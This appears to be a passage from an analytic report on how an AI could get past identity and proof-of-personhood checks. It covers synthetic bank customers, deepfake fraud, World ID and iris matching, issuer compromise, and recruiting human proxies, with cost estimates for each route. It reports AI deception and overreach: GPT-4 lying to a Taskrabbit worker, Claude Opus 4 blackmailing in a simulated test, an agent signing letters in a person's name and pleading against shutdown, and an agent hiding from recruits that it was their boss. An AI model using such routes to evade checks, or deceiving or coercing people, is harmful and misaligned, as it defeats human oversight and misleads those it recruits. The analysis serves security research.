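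The bank could reject everyone it flags, but it would lose 9,900 good customers. Reviewing all 19,400 cases at ten minutes each would take more than 3,200 hours. Suppose all the false applicants used generated faces, and the reviewers judged only the faces and caught 31% of the fakes, as Gray and colleagues' participants did. They would clear 6,555 of the 9,500 false applicants the software had caught, and the bank would end up with 7,055 false customers instead of 500. The reviewers need evidence that the software did not have, such as an answer from the office that issued the document.

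Having software sort the applications first does help reviewers in one way, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If reviewers checked every application, one in a hundred would be false, but if they checked only the flagged ones, about one in two would be. *You shall not pass*, a study of how people detect rare fake IDs, found that telling people about their mistakes helped only in some circumstances, so training is unlikely to remove the problem.

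The figure of 500 also assumes that each false applicant tries only once. If the 9,500 whom the detector caught each tried again with a new face, and nothing connected the two attempts, another 475 would pass.

### Invented customers at real banks

In an alert of 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024) told banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since the previous year. Criminals had used AI to alter or generate pictures of driving licences and passports, and combined generated pictures with stolen or invented personal details. Some had opened accounts, which they used to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds.

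FinCEN's alert is good evidence that such identities can pass real checks, but it does not show how often they do. FinCEN did not say how many accounts or attempts there were, and banks could report only the cases they suspected. There seem to be no later official figures. The alert describes human criminals using AI tools and does not mention an AI opening accounts for itself.

Banks often discovered the fakes by re-examining documents they had already accepted. An image search might match the customer's portrait to an online gallery of generated faces. FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks because a deepfake may respond inconsistently. It warns that a false applicant may try to avoid these checks by reporting repeated technical trouble or asking to communicate some other way. But honest customers have technical trouble too, and a bank that refused everyone who reported it would shut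 out many people with old phones.

### The Arup video call

The perpetrators of the best-known deepfake fraud impersonated real people rather than inventing one, and they faced no formal identity check. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

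Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that, according to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had found video and audio on YouTube of the people they imitated. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. Police received a report on 29 January.

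Arup later said the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems, according to Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*. The employee had permission to send the money and treated familiar faces and voices as proof of who was asking, so the fraudsters did not need to break in. The colleagues he saw all appeared on the same video call, so seeing several of them was weaker proof than it may have seemed. Calling the chief financial officer on a number the company already had would probably have exposed the fraud.

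The fraud also depended on the five bank accounts, which somebody had to open or take over. Even when a convincing face persuades an employee to send money, the fraudsters need an account to receive it.

### False job applicants

A company may hire a remote worker whom nobody there has met. *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop*, by Andrew Losowsky (The Markup, January 2026), describes what followed a single advertisement for a remote job. The advertisement attracted AI-written applications and an impersonator, and led to a scam in which someone posed as a recruiter. An applicant may also be a real worker using an invented name, as in the schemes that placed North Koreans in American jobs.

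Estimates of how common this is are weak. Red Hot Cyber reports that 6% of candidates in a survey by the research company Gartner admitted taking part in interview fraud, which can include a real person having somebody else sit the interview. Gartner also predicts that a quarter of candidate profiles will be fake by 2028, a forecast repeated by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. Gartner sells advice to employers on this problem, and fake profiles are so easy to submit that even an accurate forecast would be a poor guide to how many false applicants get hired.

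Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025) reported that Google, Cisco and McKinsey had restored face-to-face interviews for part of their hiring. A recruitment firm in Dallas estimated that 30% of its clients' interview requests were for in-person meetings, up from 5% a year earlier.

False identities are only one reason companies are returning to in-person interviews. In *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews*, Shibu (2025) writes that recruiters had caught candidates reading out answers from AI during video calls. McKinsey first required an in-person meeting to see how candidates got on with people, and only later came to value it as protection against fraud. The rise in in-person interviews therefore doesn't measure how many invented people apply for jobs.

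An in-person interview is still a strong check on an AI, which would have to send a human. It may also deter fewer honest applicants than a strict document rule would. Gartner (2025) found that 62% of candidates said they would be more likely to apply to an organisation that required in-person interviews. But people who live far away or find travel difficult may disagree, and an employer that meets candidates without checking their documents still hasn't verified who they are.

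### Why the issuer's record matters

An invented person can have a convincing face and a well-made document, but no passport office has a record of them. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) defines a counterfeit as a document made outside the issuing authority in an attempt to reproduce a genuine one. A counterfeit passport may look identical to a genuine one in a photograph, but the chip can distinguish them because only the issuing country can produce its digital signature.

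The bank can also ask the issuer whether the document number, name and date of birth belong together, which they do not for an invented person. A stolen identity passes this check because its details are real, and a stolen passport also passes the chip check. But the thief's face still has to match the portrait of the passport's owner. Face matching is most useful here, and it did best in the DHS tests. When a bank checks both the record and the face, an attacker has a harder task than inventing somebody, because it must imitate a particular person well enough to pass the liveness check or get that person to help.

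A credit agency's file is much weaker evidence of identity than a passport office's, because fraudsters can influence what it contains. Biometric Update, summarising a Federal Reserve paper, describes how a criminal applies for credit in an invented name, keeps applying until a lender approves one of the applications, and builds up a good payment history. The criminal then "busts out", spending all the available credit and disappearing. By then, a new bank that checks the invented person's details against the credit agency's records may find a perfect match.

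Both defences fail if the bank accepts an easier substitute. Many applicants have no document with a chip, and some issuers answer banks' questions slowly or not at all. If a bank lets these applicants send a photograph of a card instead, an AI will do the same.

Monitoring accounts after they open can catch some false identities that passed the initial checks. FinCEN's warning signs include logins from a place that doesn't fit the customer, a burst of payments from a new account, money that leaves as soon as it arrives, and similar accounts that seem to act together. These signs are well suited to catching money launderers, who need to move large sums before a victim complains. An AI that sold translations and paid for a small server might show few of them, though regular payments to a cryptocurrency exchange could attract attention. If it ran a hundred accounts the same way, the bank would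 have a better chance of connecting them.

### What AI changes

Fraudsters were inventing borrowers long before they could generate faces. They had to obtain photographs, forge documents and keep each invented person's story consistent, sometimes for years before taking the money. FinCEN reports that generative AI has greatly reduced the resources needed to make convincing pictures and documents, so each attempt now costs less. Attackers can also tolerate more failures, since one who pays a tenth as much per attempt can make ten times as many on the same budget.

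AI may change the work of maintaining synthetic identities more than the work of creating them. If each invented borrower takes two hours of human attention a month, a thousand of them take 2,000 hours, or the work of about twelve full-time employees. Those employees have to be paid, make mistakes, and may talk to the police. An AI could answer the letters, make the small payments and keep track of each borrower's invented details without accomplices, for little more than the cost of running the model.

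An AI would still need two years to build a two-year credit history, and real money to repay the loans that create it. Creating more identities also gives investigators more to compare, such as faces from the same generator or accounts that pay the same server company. An AI that needed only a few identities and could wait would therefore be harder to notice than a gang that needed thousands. But where a bank insists on the issuer's own record, an invented person would fail the check however long the AI waited, so the AI would have to use a real person's identity.

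## Proof-of-personhood schemes and the aim of one credential per human

Unlike banks, most websites do not need their users' names, and many users would rather not give them. The organizers of an online petition, for example, need to check only that 10,000 signatures come from 10,000 people. Proof-of-personhood schemes are designed to show that each account belongs to a real human and that the scheme has counted that person only once.

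### Why somebody has to do the counting

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed how hard it is to limit each person to one identity when nobody is in charge. He was writing about networks of computers that store files for one another. Such a network might keep copies of a file on three computers so that losing one does no harm, but if one person secretly runs all three, the copies can disappear together.

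In Douceur's model, computers know one another only through messages. The other assumptions favour the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Without an authority to vouch for newcomers, a member can be sure that two identities belong to different computers only by setting them a task that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute.

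Suppose the honest member with the weakest computer can barely solve one puzzle in the minute allowed. Someone with a computer a hundred times as powerful can solve a hundred, and so pass as a hundred members. Making the puzzles harder would shut out the honest members with the weakest computers. The network also has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise someone could use one computer to solve puzzles one after another, gaining a new identity each time without limit.

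Members might instead admit anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. But if ten members are enough, an attacker who holds ten identities can vouch for any number of new ones. Members also have to coordinate when they test newcomers. If 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker can approach them ten at a time, under a new name for each group, and end up with 100 identities.

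Douceur concluded that a network with no central authority can prevent one participant from posing as many only under three conditions. All members must have nearly equal resources, they must all test every identity at the same time, and the number of members required to vouch for an identity must exceed the number of dishonest members. He thought no large network could meet these conditions. AI makes equal resources even less likely, because a data centre can hold thousands of conversations at once and a person can hold only one or two.

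The alternative is a trusted authority, and some systems depend on one implicitly. Douceur's example is a network that tells computers apart by their internet addresses, which makes it dependent on whoever allocates them. If the allocation rules change, the protection may disappear even though the network itself hasn't changed. A website that counts phone numbers depends in the same way on phone companies, including those in countries where a number sells for eight cents.

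### Everyone in one place at one time

Human bodies come much closer than computers to meeting Douceur's conditions. Ford and Strauss (2008) point out in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* that a person can acquire several phones, addresses and even passports, but has only one body, which can be in only one place at a time.

Under one proposal, people would gather at local parties on one day each year. Each attendee would get a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off and a paper certificate with a login name and password. Nobody would ask for names. Attendees could then open one account at each participating website. The organisers' server would handle the login and give each website a different identity for the same person, so two websites could not match a professional profile with a dating profile.

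Ford and Strauss compare this to a masked ball that admits no latecomers. The hosts can throw out a guest who misbehaves without unmasking them, and the guest cannot come back in another costume. They think people blame anonymity too much, and that the trouble with most online accounts is that users can discard them and open new ones.

An AI cannot attend a party, so it would need a different human to attend for each certificate, all on the same day. The weak point is that organisers could print more certificates than they had guests. Ford and Strauss suggest that local groups join federations and review one another's procedures, much as election officials do. They base their cost estimate on elections, which typically cost $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries and $4 to $8 in stable countries with less experience of voting. At $3 each, certificates for ten million people would cost $30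 million a year. Anyone who was ill or at work on the day might have to wait a year for the next party.

A cryptocurrency project called Idena moved the gathering online by having its members solve picture puzzles at the same moment. It had several thousand members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues. Members don't have to travel, but the scheme can't check that they are physically present, so its security depends on the puzzles. A program that could solve them could also solve many sets at once, like the powerful computer Douceur describes.

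### Friends, documents and biometrics

Vouching suits people better than computers, because people know one another. It is good evidence that somebody exists, but Adler and colleagues warn that it doesn't reliably show that the person has enrolled only once. For example, a woman's colleagues and her football team could each honestly vouch for her under a different name, without knowing about each other. Proof of Humanity, a scheme in which applicants posted a video of themselves and found a member to vouch for them, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

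Government documents supply the authority that Douceur said was needed. An issuer can record each passport number used to get a credential and refuse that number next time. It doesn't have to record which credential the person received. But someone with two nationalities can hold two passports, and hundreds of millions of people have no official document.

The record of used passport numbers needs more protection than scrambling, because the numbers are short enough that a computer could scramble every possible one and look for matches. In *Proof-of-Uniqueness*, Vozda, Peresini and colleagues (2026) build their registry on a threshold OPRF, in which several servers jointly turn an input into a fixed code without seeing the input, so no server can test guesses alone.

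Biometric schemes compare each new applicant's iris or fingerprint, which nearly everyone has, with a record of everyone already enrolled. Because the record lasts, these schemes don't need to gather people together, as schemes that use a temporary mark such as a hand stamp do. People object to the lasting record because they can't replace an iris if the data leaks.

Ford still preferred pseudonym parties in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020). He argues that documents, biometrics and trust networks leave people open to exclusion, coercion, and the loss or theft of their identity, and that an online democracy should establish who counts as a person before it tries to establish who each person is. The argument is strongest for voting, where a yearly gathering is already normal. It is weaker for shops and forums, because probably few of their users would have attended a party.

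### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential that could use any of these methods. To keep to one credential per person, the issuer makes each credential expire or periodically rechecks the holder, so that a stolen one stops working. The design also requires that nobody can use the credential to link a person's activity on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites share all their data.

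In one version, the holder's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. After checking the person, the issuer adds the public key to a list. When the holder wants to join a forum, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has the secret key for some public key on the list, without revealing which one.

A standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical. A colour-blind woman holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Her friend says whether she swapped them. Someone who was guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries, so after enough correct answers she accepts that her friend can see a difference, though she never learns which ball is red.

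The forum also has to recognise someone who comes back for a second account. The phone therefore calculates a number called a nullifier from its secret key *s* and the website's name *v*:

*n* = H(*s*, *v*)

H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the phone calculated *n* correctly, so the phone cannot send a made-up number. The forum stores *n*. If the same person applies again, the phone can produce only the same *n*, and the forum rejects the application. A shop receives a different number because it has a different name. The shop and the forum cannot tell that the two numbers came from one key.

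The forum can also ban a nullifier, which makes a lost account harder to replace. The AI in the earlier example, which lost 25 accounts a month, would each month have to find 25 people who had never joined the forum.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so if the forum accepts three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts. Adler and colleagues deliberately accept this because a single worldwide issuer could dictate its terms to everyone, and a person who lost its trust would have nowhere else to go. A website can reduce duplicate accounts by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each give credentials only to their own residents.

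Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, the largest scheme of this kind. The paper states that it endorses no particular scheme. It also favours having several issuers, which does not obviously help World ID, since World ID would gain from being the only issuer.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what such a scheme should achieve. Its definitions cover resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkable use. The framework uses ideal functionalities, which means describing an imaginary helper that does the job perfectly, then proving that an attacker can do no more against the real protocol than against the helper.

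One framework combines personhood credentials from trusted authorities with relationship credentials, which people issue to one another to record real dealings. A website could ask for evidence that a visitor is unique and that other people know her. An AI using a borrowed personhood credential might struggle at first to show that other people know it, but it could earn relationship credentials by trading honestly for a while.

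The framework assumes that the authorities issuing personhood credentials are trustworthy, and no proof about the cryptography can show that a clerk checked the applicant. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration of the same two credentials, in which a company, university or community confirms that somebody is a unique person within its own ecosystem. An employee who also takes evening classes at a university could therefore be confirmed as unique by both the employer and the university.

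### World ID, step by step

World ID, formerly part of the Worldcoin project, comes from the company Tools for Humanity. A new user visits an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs both irises. The company owns the camera, so an AI would have to send a human.

The Orb turns each photograph into an iris code. According to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of the project's early technical paper, filters measure the texture at many points on the iris, and the software records each result as a few binary digits. To compare two codes, the software calculates the share of digits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their digits, like two series of coin tosses. Codes from the same eye differ in far fewer, but they rarely match exactly because lighting and focus vary, so the designers must choose how much difference still counts as a match.

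The system then compares the new code with the codes of everyone already enrolled. In the early design, described in WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a server run by Tools for Humanity made the comparison. The company later told the research firm Forrester that three outside organisations now do this jointly. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company as saying that the Orb encrypts the code before sending it and that none of the three can see the underlying data.

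*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes World's published method as secure if the organisations follow the protocol and a majority of them are honest. The guarantee would no longer apply if two of the three organisations pooled what they held.

If the newcomer's data matches nobody else's, the system stores it for future comparisons and accepts the person's credential. The phone can then produce zero-knowledge proofs and nullifiers. In the design described by WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a person always produced the same nullifier in the same context, such as one vote or one giveaway. Version 4.0, released in April 2026, generates a one-time token for each verification, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. The old credential was tied to one device, but the new version lets people use several devices and recover a lost account.

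World can also check that the person holding the phone is the person who enrolled. Wang and colleagues describe a face check that runs on the phone, and a newer draft version that would send images to a protected part of a cloud server. In both versions the user's own device takes the picture, so the check depends on the kind of liveness test that gave mixed results in the US government's trials.

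Many people with a World ID may never have seen an Orb. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), users can verify with a selfie, a government ID or an Orb, and each company decides which level it requires. A selfie is better evidence that a person is present than that they have enrolled only once.

A scheme can also count someone twice even when every biometric comparison is correct. Wang and colleagues describe a person who starts two enrolments at about the same time. Neither record is in the database yet, so both searches find no match and the person gets two credentials. They reproduced this in a model of a system other than World ID. To prevent it, a biometric database has to admit people one at a time or check again just before issuing each credential, whereas Douceur's network had to test everyone at once.

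### How often a newcomer would match a stranger

Any comparison of two people's irises has some small chance *f* of a false match. With *N* people already enrolled, a newcomer who has never enrolled faces *N* such comparisons. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *f*

where the approximation holds while the result is small. World reported 18 million people enrolled at an Orb in April 2026. To refuse no more than 1% of honest newcomers at that size, *f* must be about 5.6 in ten billion. For 8 billion people, it must be 1.25 in a trillion.

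Even these rates would leave many people out. Early applicants face fewer comparisons than later ones, so the average risk of a wrongful refusal is about half the risk for the last applicant. A scheme that reached 8 billion people with *f* at 1.25 in a trillion would wrongly refuse about 40 million of them. They would have trouble appealing, because an anonymous scheme has no name or file to consult, and an honest person who was falsely matched looks the same as someone trying to enroll twice.

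Requiring both eyes to match greatly reduces false matches. WorldDAO gives a deliberately cautious early estimate of one false match per million single-eye comparisons. If a match on either eye counted, the rate would double to two in a million, and a newcomer would have a 50% chance of being wrongly refused once about 350,000 people had enrolled. If both eyes had to match, and the two matches were independent, the rate would be one in a trillion, which is low enough to enroll the whole world.

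But requiring both eyes to match before rejecting someone as a duplicate lets more people enrol twice. On the same estimate, the software fails to recognise an eye it has seen before 0.5% of the time. A failure on one eye is enough to let a person enrol again, so a second enrolment succeeds about 1% of the time. If a match on either eye were enough for rejection, the software would have to fail on both eyes, which would happen about once in 40,000 attempts.

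Published error rates give very different impressions of whether this can work:

| Basis | False matches per comparison | Newcomers refused at 18 million | At 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, both eyes, looser setting | 2 in 100 million | 30% | Nearly all |
| NIST, both eyes, stricter setting | 2 in a billion | 3.5% | Nearly all |
| One eye, strict setting, as cited by Daugman | 1 in 40 billion | 0.05% | 18% |
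| WorldDAO, cautious estimate, both eyes | 1 in a trillion | 0.002% | 0.8% |
| Daugman's prediction, both eyes | 1 in 10²⁰ | Almost none | Almost none |

The NIST figures come from a test of one algorithm, last updated in May 2026, with 500,000 people in the database. NIST reports how often a search for someone who was not enrolled wrongly found a match, and the table converts this into a rate per comparison. The lower rates come from *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* by Daugman, who devised the usual way of encoding irises. NIST measured the single-eye rate in an experiment with 1.2 trillion comparisons, but the rate for both eyes is a prediction.

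The gap is smaller than it looks because designers can partly choose the false-match rate. A system that requires closer agreement between two codes makes fewer false matches but misses more people who have enrolled before. In the NIST test, making false matches ten times rarer raised the share of missed people only from 0.51% to 0.61%. Daugman reports that designers can often make false matches at least 10,000 times rarer without doubling the misses. A database of 8 billion people would need false matches to be 16,000 times rarer than at the looser NIST setting. A miss rate of around 1% therefore seems possible, though nobody has tested a database of that size.

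The predictions also depend on a person's two eyes being almost independent. Daugman found this to be true for his own method, but according to NIST, he later remarked that some newer deep-learning matching software measures a stronger resemblance between a person's left and right eyes. If a stranger's left eye resembles someone's, their right eyes are then more likely to resemble each other too, so squaring the single-eye rate gives too low a figure. WorldDAO reports that Tools for Humanity has replaced parts of its software with deep learning, so the company's own measurements would be more useful here than Daugman's.

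Wrongful refusals may also be more common in some groups than in others. Daugman finds less random variation in the irises of some ethnic groups, including a West African sample. His figures imply that, at the same setting, false matches would be about 58 times as common among people at the low end of the range of variation as among those at the high end. This difference would hardly matter at a rate of one in 10²⁰, but it would matter at rates close to the 1% limit.

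Faces are far less distinctive. Daugman treats one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good result for face recognition under varied conditions. At that rate, a group of 38 people probably contains two whom the software would confuse. Even a system a thousand times better would falsely match each newcomer, on average, to 18 of 18 million people. Cheating is also more successful against face recognition. In Wang and colleagues' tests, people who changed their appearance got past a duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts.

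For irises, a miss rate of 0.51% would mean about 196 visits for each extra credential. At the $20 per attempt used earlier, that comes to about $3,900, and the staff would probably notice the visitor long before then. Someone trying to avoid a match might need fewer visits, since NIST counted accidental misses. But finding a second person would usually be cheaper.

### Enrolment and the regulators

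World is large for a new scheme but far from universal. Adler and colleagues report that it had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* cites the company's chief product officer as saying that, as of April 2026, 18 million people had enrolled their irises and had used their credentials 150 million times, or about eight times each. Those enrolled are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that required an Orb visit today would exclude almost everyone.

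Data protection authorities have slowed World's growth in several countries. Kenya's government suspended sign-ups in August 2023, and in May 2025 the country's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it scanned minors and that people could not withdraw their consent. World accused the agency of circumventing European Union law.

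Bavaria's data protection authority supervises World for the whole EU. In December 2024 it ordered World to introduce a data deletion procedure that complied with EU law. World appealed, and wanted the courts to decide whether its way of protecting iris codes makes them legally anonymous. In July 2025 Biometric Update reported that World had paused its German operations to update the Orb, and that it might be ordered to stop operating in the Philippines.

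World can reasonably argue that the data are much safer than a folder of photographs, because none of the three organisations can read a code alone and a thief who broke into one would get little. But together the organisations check whether a person has registered before, and data that make this possible are hard to call anonymous. Forrester reports that privacy advocates hold a similar view and also find the rules on how the company may use the data unclear.

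A right to deletion also conflicts with the aim of counting each person once. Suppose a forum bans a man, and he asks World to delete his iris code. If he keeps his credential, he can enrol again and hold two. If World cancels it, he can enrol again with a new key, which produces new nullifiers, so the forum will not recognise him. World could make people wait before enrolling again, or keep just enough data to recognise them, but then it would not have deleted everything. Cancelling the right credential also requires some link between the iris code and the key, which weakens the privacy that the scheme promises.

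### A dishonest issuer

A website that accepts personhood credentials has to trust the issuer instead of the user. An issuer could add keys that belong to no human to its list, and the cryptography would treat them as valid. Because the proofs hide which key is in use, websites could not identify the false ones. If an issuer with a million real members added 10,000 false keys, those keys would make up about 1% of its list but could account for a tenth of the signatures on a petition with 100,000.

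An AI might get false keys by getting into the computer that keeps the issuer's list, as Mythos 5 got into a security company's database. It would not need a corrupt employee or have to break the cryptography. An issuer's list would be a more valuable target than that database, though the issuer would presumably guard it better.

Outside auditors can compare the number of keys with the number of people who enrolled. This is easiest at a pseudonym party, where any guest can count the people present. It is harder for a biometric scheme such as World's, because auditors see only iris codes and have to trust the device that made them. World has published the designs of its device, the Orb, which helps, but Adler and colleagues point out that this does not fully settle whether a particular device can be trusted. A website that accepts several issuers limits the damage from an unreliable one, because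 it can drop that issuer without losing all its users.

An issuer can also harm people by refusing them credentials. Adler and colleagues worry that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, making their posts look less believable than everyone else's. Bans could also become permanent. Someone who breaks a website's rules by accident can usually open a new account today, but a limit of one credential per person could prevent that. A court or an ombudsman could hear appeals, though the person might have to give up their anonymity.

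### When the holder hands the account to an AI

A human who gets a credential can still sign in and let an AI use the account, and the website receives the same credential either way. Adler and colleagues expect people to do this for money, in what they call authentication farms, if websites don't limit how often someone can open accounts with a credential. Some holders will do it openly and for good reasons, and a website may welcome a customer's AI assistant.

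Checking the holder's face again shows only that the right person was present at that moment, so it does not stop someone from keeping an account open for an AI. If the check takes ten seconds and happens once a month, this would take the person two minutes a year. More frequent checks would make it more tiresome, but they would also annoy every honest user. Adler and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as an account that is active at all hours, but that means returning to the behavioural tests that AI is learning to pass.

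A limit of one credential per person does restrict how much one person's help can achieve on any one website. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for the public's views on internet regulation, bots sent nearly 18 million comments, according to Adler and colleagues. Under a rule of one comment per credential, the organisers would have needed about as many willing people as World has enrolled in total. The same holds for votes, product reviews and free trials.

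Limiting each human to one credential helps much less when an AI needs only one account. Several copies of an AI can share an account, as AISI's agents did, and even a single account can be useful if it can rent servers or receive payments. A website can cap each account's activity, for instance at 20 posts a day, but a bank cannot sensibly cap every customer's spending at an ordinary person's level, because some customers run businesses.

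Unlinkable use even helps such an AI a little, because websites cannot warn one another about a credential's holder. If a marketplace bans the AI's account for fraud, a payment service that relies on the same credential will receive an unfamiliar nullifier with a clean record. The AI would need credentials from a hundred people to open a hundred accounts on one website, but it could open one account on each of a hundred participating websites with a single person's credential.

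## People recruited to pass checks for an AI

A human proxy is a person who, knowingly or not, passes an identity check on behalf of an AI or another hidden party. Unlike an invented customer, a proxy has her own passport, and the passport office has a record of her. She can turn her head for the camera and visit a branch if the bank asks.

She has all five properties that identity checks test, and everything the bank concludes about her is true. The bank's only mistake is assuming that she will decide what happens to the account afterwards. Stricter checks do not correct this. A better document scanner makes forgery more expensive, but a genuine passport still passes, so an AI may respond by recruiting people.

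Proxies can also be cheap. If people charge $150 to open an account, and four in five of those paid do as they promised, each account opened costs $187.50 on average. In the earlier examples, an account in an invented name cost about $4,400, or $290 if injected videos passed the liveness check half the time.

### How much the proxy knows

A willing helper knows that an AI will use the account and is happy about it. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Lending a model a bank account is a much bigger step than protesting, but an AI would need only a few people to take it. These helpers might charge nothing and would be unlikely to report the arrangement.

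Other proxies do the job for money without asking who the customer is or why they want it done. Someone paid $15 to open an email account and hand over the password may guess that the customer is a spammer, but they have no reason to find out, and it makes little difference to them whether the customer is a person or a program.

A deceived proxy believes a false story. For example, she may let money pass through her own account because she thinks a foreign company has hired her to handle its payments. Once she realizes the story is false, she is likely to stop and may go to the police.

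Some people pass a check because they fear what will happen if they refuse. In a simulated test that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 usually tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. There seems to be no public case of an AI threatening a real person to get through an identity check.

People can move between these groups. A woman who starts to doubt her employer's story but carries on for the money no longer counts as deceived. This matters in court because fraud and money-laundering offences usually require that the person knew, or at least suspected, what was going on.

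### What GPT-4 did on Taskrabbit

The best-known case of an AI recruiting a person to pass a check comes from a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. Cox reported the test for Vice in 2023, relying on a short description by OpenAI. A worker from Taskrabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. According to the description, the worker then provided the results of the check.

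The transcript in Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the testers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid solving service called 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a Taskrabbit account, an email address, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed and described the screen to it in text.

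GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account in about 15 minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and got the answer.

The website responded with another CAPTCHA, and the worker asked, half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide the truth and make up an excuse, then lied about its eyesight. The published instructions did not tell it to lie, although giving it a false name suggested deception. The worker solved the puzzle, but GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip before entering the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher then ended the test.

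The lie achieved very little, because the worker had opened the account before asking the question, and the answer after the lie came too late. Including the tip, the bill was about $31.50 for three solved CAPTCHAs, more than 2,000 times what commercial services charge for most of them.

Later accounts have given the model more credit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes to it a "sophisticated capacity for social engineering" and describes it as reaching a website that blocked its progress, although the testers had built the whole task around the CAPTCHA. The transcript is good evidence that a 2023 model could write a job description, deal politely with a worker and invent a cover story, but poor evidence that the model would have thought of hiring somebody.

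### Agents that asked people for help

Newer agents have approached people with much less guidance. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes Cass, an agent that the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built and equipped with email, social media and a payment card. They asked it to report a pothole in London. It filed a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name, making her its proxy without her agreement.

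Cass later designed a mug and opened an online shop. The team told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor to explain its situation and pitched the mug to the Science Museum, but sold nothing. This was one agent with one deadline, so it is little evidence of how often such appeals would work. Cass also told the editor that it was an AI, a fact that a program looking for a secret proxy would probably hide.

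Andon Labs, which tests agents by putting them in charge of small businesses, had more success. Its agents recruited people looking for ordinary jobs. When the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Another agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Luna did not tell them in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss, according to SFist (2026).

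But Andon Labs, a human-run company, formally employs the workers. It also signed the shop's lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker, people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs, not the shop workers, passes identity checks for Luna, and it does so openly, knowing whom it is helping. An AI with no company behind it could probably write equally good job advertisements, but it could not offer applicants the same guaranteed wages and legal protection.

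### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software agents search for people, post tasks and release payment without opening a browser. It had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, and in December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, so growth has almost stopped. The site's home page does not show how many tasks have been completed.

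Independent counts suggest that AI agents have hired few people through public listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Posters had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those showed no workers. Across all the listings, workers had filled fewer than 3% of 12,049 places. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports 779 listings on 31 May that advertised a real task, of which posters had cancelled 404. Two rival websites had one listing between them.

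Some people do get paid. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. The customer was a Hungarian artist trying out the site. Another person earned €9 for walking in slow circles outside Porto's city hall. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, describes a reporter who looked for work on the site and ended up with a job putting up flyers, which turned out to be advertising for an AI company.

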